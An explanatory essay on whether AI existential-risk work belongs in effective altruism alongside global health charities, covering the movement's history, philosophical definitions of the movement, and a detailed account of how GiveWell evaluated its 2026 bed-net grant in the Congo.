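# Whether effective altruism should include existential risk from AI alongside global health charities

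## What effective altruism is and how the dispute began

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to help others as much as possible with a given amount of money or time, and acting on the answer. The name also refers to the movement of donors, researchers, charity staff, and thousands of people who chose a career at least partly on these grounds. Some members pay for bed nets that protect children from malaria, while others try to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Since about 2015, members and critics have argued over whether the work on AI belongs alongside the work on global health.

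### What effective altruism asks of people

The closest thing to an official definition comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, led the drafting and explained the choices behind it in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). The definition adopts impartiality as a working assumption, so everyone's wellbeing counts equally and a child in Malawi matters as much as a child next door. It leaves open how much anyone must give, and the demand to do the most good applies only to what a person has already decided to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted no duty of sacrifice in the definition.

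That demand makes people compare options, which can matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a careers-advice charity within the movement, describes data on how much ill health various treatments prevent per dollar. The best in the sample, such as childhood vaccinations, prevented about 10 times as much as the average treatment and about 60 times as much as the median. The original analysis contained mistakes that overstated the top result, but 80,000 Hours says the top treatments still ranked highest after correction. If the spread is anything like that wide, a donor does far more good by switching from a middling programme to an excellent one than by doubling the donation.

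People also have to be willing to drop a favourite cause when the comparison favours another. 80,000 Hours gives its own history as an example. Its founders started from global poverty in 2009, then looked at factory farming, then at the interests of future generations, and by 2016 were writing that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of their lifetimes. They see these changes as learning, but a sceptic may see drift, and their willingness to change their minds does not show which it was.

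MacAskill counts surveys, theoretical models and rigorous argument as evidence, along with randomised trials, which is a broader definition than many outsiders assume. The movement made its reputation with charities whose methods had been tested in such trials, which assign people by chance to receive a programme or go without, and then compare the groups. But MacAskill thinks it would be naive to rely on trials alone, because nobody can run one on a question such as the probability of human extinction in the next two centuries.

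### Four terms

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), a Cardiff University philosophy blog post, uses the example of a £100 donation that buys 20 nets, with value measured in added years of life. In one very lucky outcome, the nets save ten five-year-olds who each live to seventy, adding 650 years. If the chance of that is 1%, it contributes 6.5 years to the expected value. If we invent a second outcome, a 10% chance that the nets save exactly one such child (65 years), it contributes another 6.5. If the nets otherwise save nobody, the expected value is 13 years of life, although no single outcome yields 13. These figures are far too optimistic, since 80,000 Hours puts the cost of saving a child's life through the best charities at about $3,000.

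*Marginal* means concerning the next dollar or worker, rather than the average of those already committed. A charity might cover every village along a main road at $5 a net, leaving only villages two days upriver, where each net costs $9 to deliver. The average cost so far is $5, but a donor deciding today should use the marginal cost of $9.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant or the worker. If a health ministry was going to buy the same bed nets next month, a donor who buys them now gets them hung a month sooner and frees part of the ministry's budget. That difference is the donor's impact, and it may be much smaller than one would guess from the number of children sleeping under the nets.

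An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition covers a war that killed everyone, and also a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed comparatively few people. A nuclear war that killed 99% of people would be the worst disaster in history, but it would not meet the definition if civilisation recovered.

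### Nets and AI

The mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa bite mostly at night. A net over the bed keeps them off a sleeping child, and the insecticide in its fibres kills many of those that land on it. Charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation pay for nets and have partners hand them out free. Researchers have tested nets in randomised trials, and people can check a particular distribution by counting how many nets are hanging over beds.

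AI risk work is research, policy and other work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. The two main fears 80,000 Hours names are that humans will lose control of autonomous systems and that dictators or others will use AI to concentrate power. Technical researchers address the first by looking for ways to give a system the goals its makers intended (alignment) and to keep it in check if that fails (control). 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people do this research. Policy specialists work on rules for developers, independent testing and agreements between states. If all this work succeeds in preventing a catastrophe, nobody will be able to identify the people it saved.

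In one sentence listing the movement's achievements for 2016, MacAskill says its members protected 6.5 million children with bed nets and gave "significant impetus and support" to AI safety as a mainstream area of research. He counts the people protected by the nets, but doesn't say there how much safer the support for AI safety research made anyone. Much of the later dispute starts from this difference.

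### The early organisations

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York in 2007. It evaluates charities, mostly in global health, and recommends the few it judges to do the most good per dollar. In the same year Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, conceived Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill formally launched in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income, and the early pledge committed that money to fighting poverty in developing countries. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named for roughly the number of hours in a working life, which expanded the focus from where to give to which career to choose.

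The two Oxford groups then needed a shared legal body and a name for it. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) recalls that people in the circle had been jokingly calling themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders". Seventeen of them voted on a name in December 2011. The Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly over candidates that included the Rational Altruist Community and the Effective Utilitarian Community. MacAskill had expected the Centre to exist only on paper, with no public presence, and he doubted that such an abstract idea would catch on.

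Large-scale funding came through GiveWell. In 2011 it began a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, to look at grants riskier than the proven programmes GiveWell was known for. The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) claims that its global health grants have saved over 100,000 lives and that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety, beginning in 2015. These are a funder's assessments of its own work, but they do establish that a single organisation has paid for both causes for more than a decade.

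### Was AI a late arrival?

People often say that effective altruism began with malaria nets and took up AI later. The early wording of the pledge and 80,000 Hours' order of events fit that account, but the founders' biographies fit it less well.

Ord was already working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, and he and Ord had written together as early as 2004. Edge's short biography, *Toby Ord*, presents global poverty as Ord's earlier work and threats to humanity as his current research, but the two overlapped more than this suggests. Nick Beckstead, who helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, was writing a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future.

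The movement's early literature shows the same overlap. *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (Muehlhauser, 2013) lists poverty reduction, animal suffering, the far future, and "meta" work, which promotes effective altruism and guides its decisions. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit doing theoretical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, so he had a reason to include the far future. But an early *EA Handbook* also covered both poverty and extinction risk, with a chapter by GiveWell on why a dollar goes further overseas and, two places later, one called "Preventing Human Extinction". One of that chapter's three authors was Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing that the rich must help the distant poor.

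People on the AI side of the dispute had used the name before the movement adopted it. Readers who commented on MacAskill's account pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had written of an "effective altruist" in 2007. Someone who was evidently Yudkowsky replied that this was a single use and declined credit for coining the term. Another reader found a 2003 page titled "EffectiveAltruism" on a website for people interested in the "Singularity", the expected arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Its author compared a $1,000 gift to an AIDS foundation with support for Singularity work, and preferred the second. This comparison, which is central to the present dispute, was therefore made under the same name four years before GiveWell existed. Nobody has shown that the seventeen voters had the page in mind, and they could easily have combined two ordinary words independently.

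Several founders were thinking about AI and extinction from the beginning, while the movement's public message was about poverty. These causes received large-scale funding and a prominent place on the programme only later. A donor who joined in 2010 to fight malaria could fairly say that the movement had changed, even if Ord's own interests had not.

### Dylan Matthews at the 2015 conference

The change became a public quarrel in August 2015. The Effective Altruism Global conference met from 31 July to 2 August on a Google campus in Mountain View, California, and held a panel on AI risk that included Bostrom, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended and described the weekend in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, 2015).

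He wrote as a sympathiser who had known the movement since 2013. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), he remembered its early members as a small clique of philosophy enthusiasts giving away modest incomes. The 2015 article praises GiveWell for pushing philanthropy towards evidence and effective altruists for taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. His main complaint was that a movement once mostly about global poverty was becoming one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He explained, in a passage that Philanthropy Daily (2015) quoted, that this claim depends on counting all the people who will never live if humanity dies out. He objected that such calculations let a minuscule probability justify almost anything.

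Matthews's complaint reflected a suspicion of the movement's membership, which he found very white, very male and full of technology workers. He thought the movement's ideas increasingly reflected these members' class and interests. Computer science graduates, he wrote, had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was computer science research. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he also warned that if too much money went to groups that recruit and raise funds for the movement, the movement would become very good at expanding itself and not necessarily good at helping people.

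Matthews's conversations at a single conference, held on a technology company's campus, are weak evidence of what the whole movement was doing. MIRI, which had no motive to play down interest in AI, wrote the same month that most effective altruists worked on other things. Matthews was right that the movement was shifting toward AI, as the later path of 80,000 Hours shows. His point about computer scientists is a good reason to check their argument carefully, since people do tend to find their own profession important, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Some of the people making the argument, including Bostrom and Ord, were philosophers.

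MIRI's reply also gave a reason for its presence at such a conference, saying that it had ties to the movement largely because both looked for problems that were important, neglected and possible to make progress on. It held that an AI catastrophe was likely if nobody acted, but said it would put other urgent projects first if it came to think the risk very unlikely. MIRI took donations for this research, so its word alone is weak evidence. But it could cite Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI that June for the Open Philanthropy Project, where he was to look into nutrition science among other areas.

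### Belonging, money and careers

Matthews's article and the replies to it run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether AI risk work counts as effective altruism at all. The answer depends on what makes any cause part of effective altruism. A cause could qualify and still deserve very little money, just as malaria research is still medicine when a health service decides to spend more on tuberculosis.

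One question is how donors should divide their money between the two causes. The answer depends on what an additional dollar would achieve in each, and on how much donors should trust the estimates for each. Calling one cause a "rounding error" next to the other is a crude way to answer, because it compares the total size of the two problems and leaves out what the next grant would do about either.

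Which career someone should choose depends as much on the person as on the cause. The essay *What is effective altruism* describes an amazing political activist who would make a mediocre AI alignment researcher. Activism may well be her best choice, even if an amazing alignment researcher should stay in alignment.

A hypothetical entomologist has spent fifteen years studying insecticide-resistant mosquitoes. She reads the case for working on AI risk and concludes that the cause belongs in effective altruism, because its defenders compare options and would change course if the evidence changed. When a wealthy friend asks where to donate his next million dollars, she recommends AI safety because she thinks few other donors would have funded the same work. She keeps studying mosquitoes herself, because she would be a beginner in AI and can name perhaps four people who could take over her laboratory.

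## What it means for a cause to belong to effective altruism

In late 2015, an essayist on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, wrote about effective altruism, existential risk and superhuman AI as though they obviously went together. A reader asked in the comments what connected them. The reader associated effective altruism with bed nets and clean water, and accepted that some members might well spend their careers on AI, perhaps because it suited them, but said that GiveWell recommended no AI charities.

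The essayist wrote that effective altruism is "an intensional movement". He also claimed that people who judge actions by the total good they produce, and try to produce as much as they can, "bump into AI pretty soon". The reader did not particularly disagree, but had found the mixture of causes odd compared with other writing on effective altruism.

If effective altruism is an intensional movement, meaning one defined by its aim rather than by a list of causes, existential risk from AI could belong to it even if the danger later proved small. But showing that people who want to do the most good will choose AI risk as a cause requires facts about the danger and assumptions about what is valuable.

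### Intension and extension

In the philosophy of language, an intension (spelled with an s) is the way a word or description picks out an object, and the extension is the object itself. "Two to the power of three" and "the number of planets" are different intensions with the same extension, the number 8. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, although the people who coined the names didn't know it. A description can also pick out different things at different times, as "the number of planets" once picked out 9. Diego Caleiro applied the idea to effective altruism in a May 2015 essay for people planning the movement's growth.

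In Caleiro's account, a way of reasoning unites effective altruists, and their causes are whatever that reasoning currently picks out. He expects the causes to change because the best use of the next dollar changes and nobody can identify it perfectly. His test is to swap a movement's central belief for its opposite and ask whether the movement survives. Catholicism would end if every Catholic became convinced that there is no God, but the effective altruists who care most about the far future would still be effective altruists if they became convinced that present people matter more. He groups peer review, universities and the US Army with effective altruism, since the Army could redesign its whole strategy and still be the Army. A society founded to hand out bed nets, however, would become a different society if it switched to vaccines.

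The planets are a less helpful example than they look, because their count fell from 9 to 8 in 2006 when astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. A critic could say that people who wanted AI in effective altruism similarly rewrote the movement's description until AI fitted. MacAskill's 2019 definition can't settle this, because AI was part of the movement by then and he meant the definition to match what members were already doing. But he also quotes five earlier descriptions, and none of them names a cause. In one from 2013, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote of doing as much good as possible with each dollar and each hour.

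### A question, a project and a set of commitments

Helen Toner, an early member of the movement, argued in *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* that effective altruism is the question of how to do the most good with the resources one has. Most movements, she wrote, are answers, as when feminists say that men and women should be equal. She regarded animal rights, extreme poverty and the welfare of future generations as best guesses, which deserve their prominence only while they look like places to do a great deal of good. She therefore thought members should ask newcomers with other causes to make their case, and should sincerely hope to learn that their own views were wrong.

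Defining effective altruism only as the question of how to do the most good is rather loose, since a nationalist can ask the same question and mean good for his own nation. One commenter suggested that the question comes with a method: count everyone about equally, compare all the options with an open mind, stay humble about the conclusions, and use evidence and reason to persuade. Toner replied that she would include these if she rewrote the post.

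MacAskill builds four conditions into his definition of effective altruism and names each. The definition is *non-normative*, meaning that it describes a project without saying that anyone must join. It is *maximising* because the aim is to do the most good possible with the resources committed. It is *science-aligned* because he takes a broad view of evidence. It is also *tentatively impartial and welfarist*, where "welfarist" means that doing good consists in promoting wellbeing.

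In his formal statement of the impartiality condition, two possible worlds that contain the same finite set of people are equally good if we can pair the people in one world with the people in the other so that both members of every pair are equally well off. A world where Amina is healthy and Ben is ill is therefore as good as one where they trade places. The condition applies only when both worlds contain the same people. A world where humanity dies out this century contains different people from one where it survives, so the condition cannot be used to compare them.

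MacAskill derives *cause neutrality*, which is openness in principle to working on any problem, from maximisation and impartial welfarism. A person committed to effective altruism will switch causes if doing so would do more for wellbeing without violating anyone's rights. The project still excludes some aims, such as protecting a rare orchid for its own sake, and it excludes donors who count compatriots for more than foreigners. MacAskill wanted some such restriction because a definition that accepted any view of the good would have let in white supremacists.

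Brian Berkey, in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, starts from what effective altruists do and what they criticise, such as gifts to rich universities and local opera houses. He finds four commitments behind this behaviour:

- People's needs and interests give us strong reasons to act.
- Everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- We should gather what evidence we can at reasonable cost and base our decisions on it as far as possible.
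- The well off have at least some obligation to help.

Berkey acknowledges that the commitment to an obligation conflicts with MacAskill's definition. He imagines a multimillionaire who gives away a tenth of one per cent of her income and chooses the charities with great care. Berkey thinks she cannot plausibly call herself an effective altruist, but on MacAskill's definition she is carrying out the project. Their disagreement is about how much people owe and doesn't affect whether AI can be one of the causes. Neither philosopher names a cause in his account of what is essential to effective altruism.

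### From the method to AI

With these accounts in place, the argument for including AI risk is short.

1. What defines effective altruism is a method: using evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most, and acting on the answer.
2. The method excludes no problem in advance, provided that work on it could improve the wellbeing of others, counted impartially.
3. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe could do that.
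4. So AI risk work is eligible to be an effective altruist cause.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. One premise, that the method excludes no problem in advance, is the principle of cause neutrality. Another, that preventing an AI catastrophe could help others, is hard to deny, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill people alive today. Someone may think the disaster is very unlikely or that the research won't help prevent it, but those are reasons to rank the work low after assessing it. The argument depends mostly on the claim that a method defines the movement, and I discuss objections to that claim below.

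The standard for eligibility is low enough that work on asteroid impacts and Dutch flood defences both meet it. Even an opera house meets it if its backers justify it by the audience's pleasure, though it compares badly with childhood vaccines. For a cause to become one of what Toner describes as the movement's best guesses, its supporters need estimates of how large the danger is, how much the work reduces it, and what the same money would do elsewhere.

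Berkey reaches the same result from his four commitments. He thinks someone who accepts all of them could consider reducing existential risk the most important use of money or see no reason to fund it ahead of poverty relief. The choice depends largely on whether it is valuable to bring more people with good lives into existence, which philosophers dispute and the commitments leave open. The commitments do give effective altruists reason to weigh people who will exist whatever we do equally with people alive today. A member who gives only to bed nets because she thinks the fears about AI are exaggerated is therefore as faithful to the method as one who gives only to AI safety. MacAskill calls such disagreements "in-house".

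### Good causes, other motives

In an example from one of Caleiro's commenters, Paul gives to the Against Malaria Foundation because he had malaria as an infant, and Mary gives because she thinks it is effective. Caleiro agreed that Mary is an effective altruist and Paul is not.

Mary's and Paul's donations give the children under the nets the same protection. The commenter wondered whether this made effective altruism a matter of motives, which would be strange in a movement so concerned with results. But Mary's way of choosing affects results because it affects what she does next. If new research showed that vitamin A supplements now save more children per dollar than nets, Mary would move her money, and Paul, whose tie is to malaria, probably wouldn't. Paul's reasons don't mean that nets are not an effective altruist cause.

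An engineer who works on AI safety only to protect her own two children is in Paul's position. She would resign if she learned that a catastrophe would spare her family. Berkey's commitments leave room for devotion to one's family but require that strangers count for something, so she is not an effective altruist on his account or on MacAskill's. Her research could still protect strangers as well as her children, and an impartial donor might sensibly pay her salary. AI safety can therefore belong to effective altruism as a cause even if some of the people working on it are not effective altruists, and we can't assume that every safety researcher at an AI company is a member of the movement.

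### Objections

Several commenters doubted that Caleiro's distinction is sharp. One brought up the skeptic movement, whose members examine claims about the paranormal. The commenter suggested that it is in theory a way of looking at the world but may have become a set of conclusions as it grew, and Caleiro agreed. The same commenter asked why he had classed 80,000 Hours as extensional, when one could say it points to whatever careers do the most good. 80,000 Hours has changed its priorities over time, which supports the commenter's view. Another commenter thought the difference was one of degree, since effective altruists have fewer fixed beliefs than a religion does. This commenter could think of only two, that the wellbeing of other sentient beings matters and that some amounts of wellbeing are greater than others.

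The commenters seem to be right about this. Even the US Army, one of Caleiro's own examples, can change its strategy but could hardly take up protecting whales. Nearly every movement holds some things fixed and leaves others open. But the argument for AI's eligibility requires only that effective altruists' fixed commitments include no list of causes, so it works without a clean division between two kinds of movement. Neither of the commenter's two beliefs is about malaria or AI.

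MacAskill and Berkey both interpret "evidence" in the definition of effective altruism more broadly than an admirer of GiveWell might. On the narrower reading, AI safety research doesn't qualify because nobody has measured a life saved by it. Berkey treats efforts for which no evidence of cost-effectiveness could exist, such as reform of political and economic institutions, as a hard question for effective altruists to work through. A rule that admitted only programmes with trials behind them would also exclude the work on voting systems and freer migration that MacAskill lists among the movement's activities.

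A critic can still say that the movement *ought* to have the stricter rule. MacAskill presents his definition as a concept designed to be useful, so quoting it doesn't answer this objection. The critic would then have to show that people who followed the stricter rule would do more good, which depends on how much weight to give an estimate that isn't based on trials.

Other critics distrust definitions and say that a movement is what its members do. One reader who liked Toner's essay thought it described what effective altruism aspires to be more than what it is. In June 2019, a reply titled "Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question" appeared on the movement's forum. MacAskill can't ignore members' conduct, because he wanted his definition to match practice.

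Judged by what its members prioritise and fund, effective altruism already included AI by 2017. In a survey that year, open to anyone, 16 per cent of respondents named AI as a top priority and 41 per cent named extreme poverty. The Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving, spent $43 million on AI risk and $118 million on global health and development. The same standard might well give a different answer for 2010. It also has the awkward consequence that opera would become an effective altruist cause if a few billionaires joined the movement and spent their fortunes on it.

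Members' conduct is more troubling as a challenge to the claim that they use the method. The LessWrong essayist himself worried that as the movement's institutions specialised in AI, poverty or careers, they would become attached to their causes and resist losing people and money to the others. If members would defend AI work or bed nets whatever they learned, they would not be using the method. The changes at 80,000 Hours are some evidence that they do use it. A large AI safety group that closed and sent its donors to GiveWell would be better evidence, because it would have gone against the trend in the movement.

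### Why GiveWell's list proves little

The LessWrong reader was right that GiveWell recommended no AI charities. The organisations Berkey describes on its list provide bed nets, malaria drugs, deworming treatment and cash for very poor people. But GiveWell chose that field, and MacAskill describes it as focused exclusively on poverty, just as Animal Charity Evaluators works only on animal welfare and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative only on existential risk. GiveWell's list also omits groups that campaign to get hens out of cages, although farm animal welfare is one of the movement's main causes. A cause's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that it falls outside effective altruism.

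A charity's absence would mean more if GiveWell had examined and rejected it. Another reader in the thread said that members commonly accepted AI as an issue by then, and disagreed mainly about whether anyone could do anything useful about it and whether particular nonprofits deserved support. The reader added that GiveWell had a blog post along those lines. Such doubts give donors a reason to hesitate before giving to those nonprofits, but they concern what a donation would achieve, which GiveWell also asks about a bed net charity. They would make little sense if AI were ineligible from the start.

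## How a bed net grant is judged

In May 2026 GiveWell approved the largest grant in its history, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving (2026) provided $212 million, partly from the $1 billion it had allocated to GiveWell's recommendations for the year, and GiveWell provided the other $64 million. People who call global health an evidence-rich cause are thinking of grants like this one. GiveWell has published most of the figures it used, so readers can see how much of the case is evidence.

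To judge a bed net grant, GiveWell's researchers estimate how many children malaria would kill if nobody had nets, what share of those deaths a net prevents, how many more children will sleep under one because of the grant, and how long the nets last. They multiply these estimates, put a value on each death averted, add other benefits, and divide by the cost. Some inputs come from trials and surveys. Others are best guesses, and a few of these affect the result as much as the measurements do.

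Most of the money goes on nets. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) lists about $180 million for roughly 80 million nets, to cover all 26 provinces between 2027 and 2029. Another $54 million would pay for 12 million more nets and a second campaign in five provinces with especially heavy malaria, if the national malaria programme and its partners agree. Most of the rest pays the Foundation to manage distribution in some provinces and to commission surveys of whether the nets reach households and stay usable.

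### How many children malaria kills

Nobody keeps reliable records of what children die of in places where malaria is common. GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of Congolese children die before their fifth birthday, which is the simple average of three sources. The Global Burden of Disease project, which models deaths worldwide, gives 6.8%, and a United Nations group gives 9.0%. The 2023–24 Demographic and Health Survey, whose interviewers went from house to house asking women about their children's births and deaths, gives 9.3%.

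GiveWell attributes 56% of these deaths to malaria. It starts from an estimate that malaria directly causes 35.5%, then adds 0.569 indirect deaths for every direct one (35.5 × 1.569 = 55.7). An indirect death is one recorded under another illness that the child would have survived without malaria. GiveWell counts these because malaria programmes have often reduced total deaths by more than the recorded malaria deaths could explain. *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), GiveWell's general report on nets, used 0.75 indirect deaths per direct death and described that figure as a highly uncertain best guess.

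The one direct check on the 56% comes from another country, Sierra Leone, where researchers took tissue samples from 294 children who had died and found that malaria had contributed to 43% of the deaths. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* treats this as broadly similar. It is 13 percentage points lower, but within the 30% margin of error that GiveWell allows on its own figure.

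The model uses the annual rate at which malaria would kill children under five if they had no nets. GiveWell estimates this rate at 0.88% in the areas of the Congo that the grant covers, or about nine in every thousand children, and at 0.25% in Zambia. A net that works equally well in both countries therefore prevents about three and a half times as many deaths in the Congo, which is a large part of why the grant went there.

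### What the trials found

The best evidence on nets is *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. It covers 23 randomised trials with more than 275,000 participants. Five of them, with about 200,000 participants, compared child deaths in places that received treated nets and places that received none. Deaths from all causes were 17% lower with nets (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), or 5.6 fewer deaths a year for every thousand children protected. Ordinary episodes of the deadliest form of malaria fell by 45%.

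Few charitable programmes have results this strong. To estimate the effect in the Congo, GiveWell starts from the 45% fall in malaria episodes rather than the 17% fall in total deaths, because the share of deaths caused by malaria varies from place to place. It assumes that malaria deaths fall in a similar proportion to episodes, then adjusts for local conditions. Two trials that counted severe cases give the assumption some support, as those cases fell by 44%. Across the places it considers, GiveWell estimates that nets reduce malaria deaths by 24% to 56% for each year of effective protection.

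All the trials took place between 1987 and 2001. Since then, many mosquito populations have evolved resistance to pyrethroids, the insecticides used on standard nets. The Cochrane reviewers were unsure how much this matters and did not consider it enough to downgrade the evidence. In its 2023 report, GiveWell lowered its estimate of how well nets work by roughly 5% to 30% to account for resistance, depending on the place and the type of net. Manufacturers now sell nets with a second insecticide to counter resistance, but GiveWell acknowledged in 2026 that there is little evidence on how long these last. It is paying for studies in Nigeria and Cameroon to find out.

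*Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an older version of the model, argued that nets had fewer child deaths left to prevent because child mortality had fallen so much since the trials. GiveWell was then scaling the 17% effect up to about 30%. The critic thought the effect had more likely shrunk, and calculated that even leaving it at 17% would raise the cost of saving a life from $11,400 to $20,500.

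The present model is less exposed to this objection, because it starts from a current estimate of malaria deaths, and a fall in malaria lowers the result. But if better clinics now save some of the children whom nets would have saved in 1990, a percentage from the old trials will still be too high. Researchers could hardly repeat the trials, since they would have to leave some villages without nets for comparison. They have to use other evidence instead. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) analysed household surveys from many countries and found substantially lower child mortality where net coverage had grown. Such surveys can mislead, because a country that hands out nets may also be improving its health care in other ways.

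### Use and wear

A net protects people only if they sleep under it. GiveWell estimates that 8% of nets in the Congo are lost before delivery, and that 87% of children under five sleep under one after a campaign. In *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), an account of a previous grant there, GiveWell worried that bad roads, corruption and limited monitoring in remote places might be hiding further losses.

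Net use is hard to measure because people tend to tell interviewers they slept under the net whether or not they did, and a proper check would require visiting unannounced at night. GiveWell's general report put the share of nets in use at 63%. Its researchers took the 70% figure from the old trials and cut it by a tenth, reasoning that families use nets less when no research team is visiting to encourage them.

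Nets also wear out, unusually fast in the Congo. GiveWell's researchers compared provinces in the 2023–24 survey by how long ago each had held a net campaign. More than 80% of infants slept under a net in the first months after a campaign, and about 50% did after two years. The researchers predict about 20% after three. Campaigns have been running 30 to 40 months apart, so many children go a year or more with little protection. Nobody is sure why the nets fail so early. Steven Brownstone, the GiveWell researcher who did much of the analysis, said in a podcast recorded in April 2026 to review earlier Congo grants that people had suggested heavy rain, poorly built houses and insects. He had looked for some of these effects in the data and found almost nothing.

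These figures are the reason for the second campaign in the five worst-affected provinces, which would shorten the gap there to 24 months. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* says staff will also collect data on whether the extra campaigns are worth the money.

### What other funders would have done

The Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria control, gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money. The Congo has about 11% of the world's malaria deaths and few other donors, so the cap leaves a funding gap. GiveWell estimates that without this grant, about 16 of the 26 provinces would have had no mass campaign between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient Giving announced a figure of 10. GiveWell's figure is the better one because GiveWell did the research, and because it matches an April estimate from the Against Malaria Foundation that 16 provinces with 74 million people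 would go without.

The grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with adding only 46 million. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With it, GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about the same amount on delivery alone. Some of GiveWell's nets therefore replace nets the Global Fund would have bought, and the number reaching households rises by about 46 million. Dividing $276 million by 46 million gives $6 for each additional net. Dividing by all 92 million would give $3 and make the grant look twice as cost-effective as it is.

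GiveWell has changed its mind about what would happen without its funding. In 2023 it assumed that Congolese campaigns would go ahead anyway and that its money only brought them forward, so it cut its estimate of the protection from each net by about a third. Brownstone said the new data on wear were part of the reason for the change. If a province's old nets are nearly useless by the time the next campaign would have come, hardly anyone there is protected in the meantime.

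A trial can't show what the Global Fund or the American government will do next year. GiveWell funded 36% of the last round of campaigns and will fund roughly two thirds of this one. One of its main doubts is whether other funders will respond by spending less on malaria in the Congo, now or later. For grants in other countries, its estimates of the chance that someone else would have provided the money range from 20% to 60%. It also commissioned the economist Justin Sandefur to examine whether its large grants fill real funding gaps, and had a draft of his report by April.

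### The cost of averting one death

GiveWell's 2023 report estimates the cost of averting a death with bed nets in Uganda, using a notional grant of $1 million. Each net costs $4.25 to deliver, 63% of nets are in use, 1.8 people sleep under each, and 17% of those people are under five. That comes to about $22 for each young child under a net, so the grant covers about 45,000 young children. The nets give two years of effective protection, or roughly 89,000 child-years. Malaria would kill 0.64% of unprotected children in a year, so about 570 would die without nets. Nets prevent 51% of those deaths, or about 290, at a cost of $3,400 each. Allowing for the chance that other funders would have paid for the nets raises the cost to about $5,000 per death averted.

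GiveWell's estimate of deaths averted by the Congo grant is 67,000. Dividing $276 million by 67,000 gives roughly $4,100 per death averted. GiveWell does not publish this figure for the grant, but it falls within the $3,000 to $8,000 range that GiveWell gave for net programmes in 2023.

The result is sensitive to the guesses. If malaria caused no indirect deaths and nothing else in the model changed, the grant would avert about 43,000 deaths at $6,500 each. No study has established the model's figure of 0.569 for indirect deaths, though hardly anyone thinks the right figure is zero.

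Delivery could also go worse than planned. The Against Malaria Foundation has bought nets for many years but has never run a distribution by itself. The plan includes 31 campaigns, up from 21 in the previous funding round, and GiveWell thinks one or two will probably be cancelled because of fighting.

### The benchmark and the value of a life

GiveWell also considers programmes that raise incomes or correct disabilities, so it can't compare grants by cost per death averted alone. It uses *moral weights*, which assign points to each kind of benefit. Doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year counts as 1 point. GiveWell (2025) assigns 134 points to averting the death of a five-year-old, 84 to that of a newborn, and 86 to that of a forty-year-old.

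In early 2019 these numbers came from the values of GiveWell's own staff, who counted a child's death as 48 and an adult's as 85. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents put more weight on saving lives, relative to income, than the staff had, and valued young children's lives well above adults'. In response, GiveWell set both figures at 100. It worked out the finer differences by age from a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, who are not a diverse group and may know little about the lives they were valuing. GiveWell says it is still unsatisfied with the result.

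The *benchmark* is the good done by giving cash to very poor people, counting only the rise in what they can consume. GiveWell puts it at about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or around $330 per unit. Until November 2025, the benchmark was a real programme in which the charity GiveDirectly gives poor households money to spend as they like. New research suggested that this programme did three or four times as much good as GiveWell had thought. GiveWell kept the benchmark at about its old value and stopped tying it to GiveDirectly, so that new estimates could still be compared with past ones.

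The Congo grant comes out at 16 times the benchmark, or about 48 units of value per $1,000 compared with the benchmark's 3. GiveWell normally funds only programmes that reach its *bar*, currently 6 times the benchmark. It sets the bar where it expects to have enough money for every programme it finds above it. Earlier in 2026, when it expected more donations, it lowered the bar from 8 to 6. A programme can therefore qualify one year and fail the next even if it does the same amount of good.

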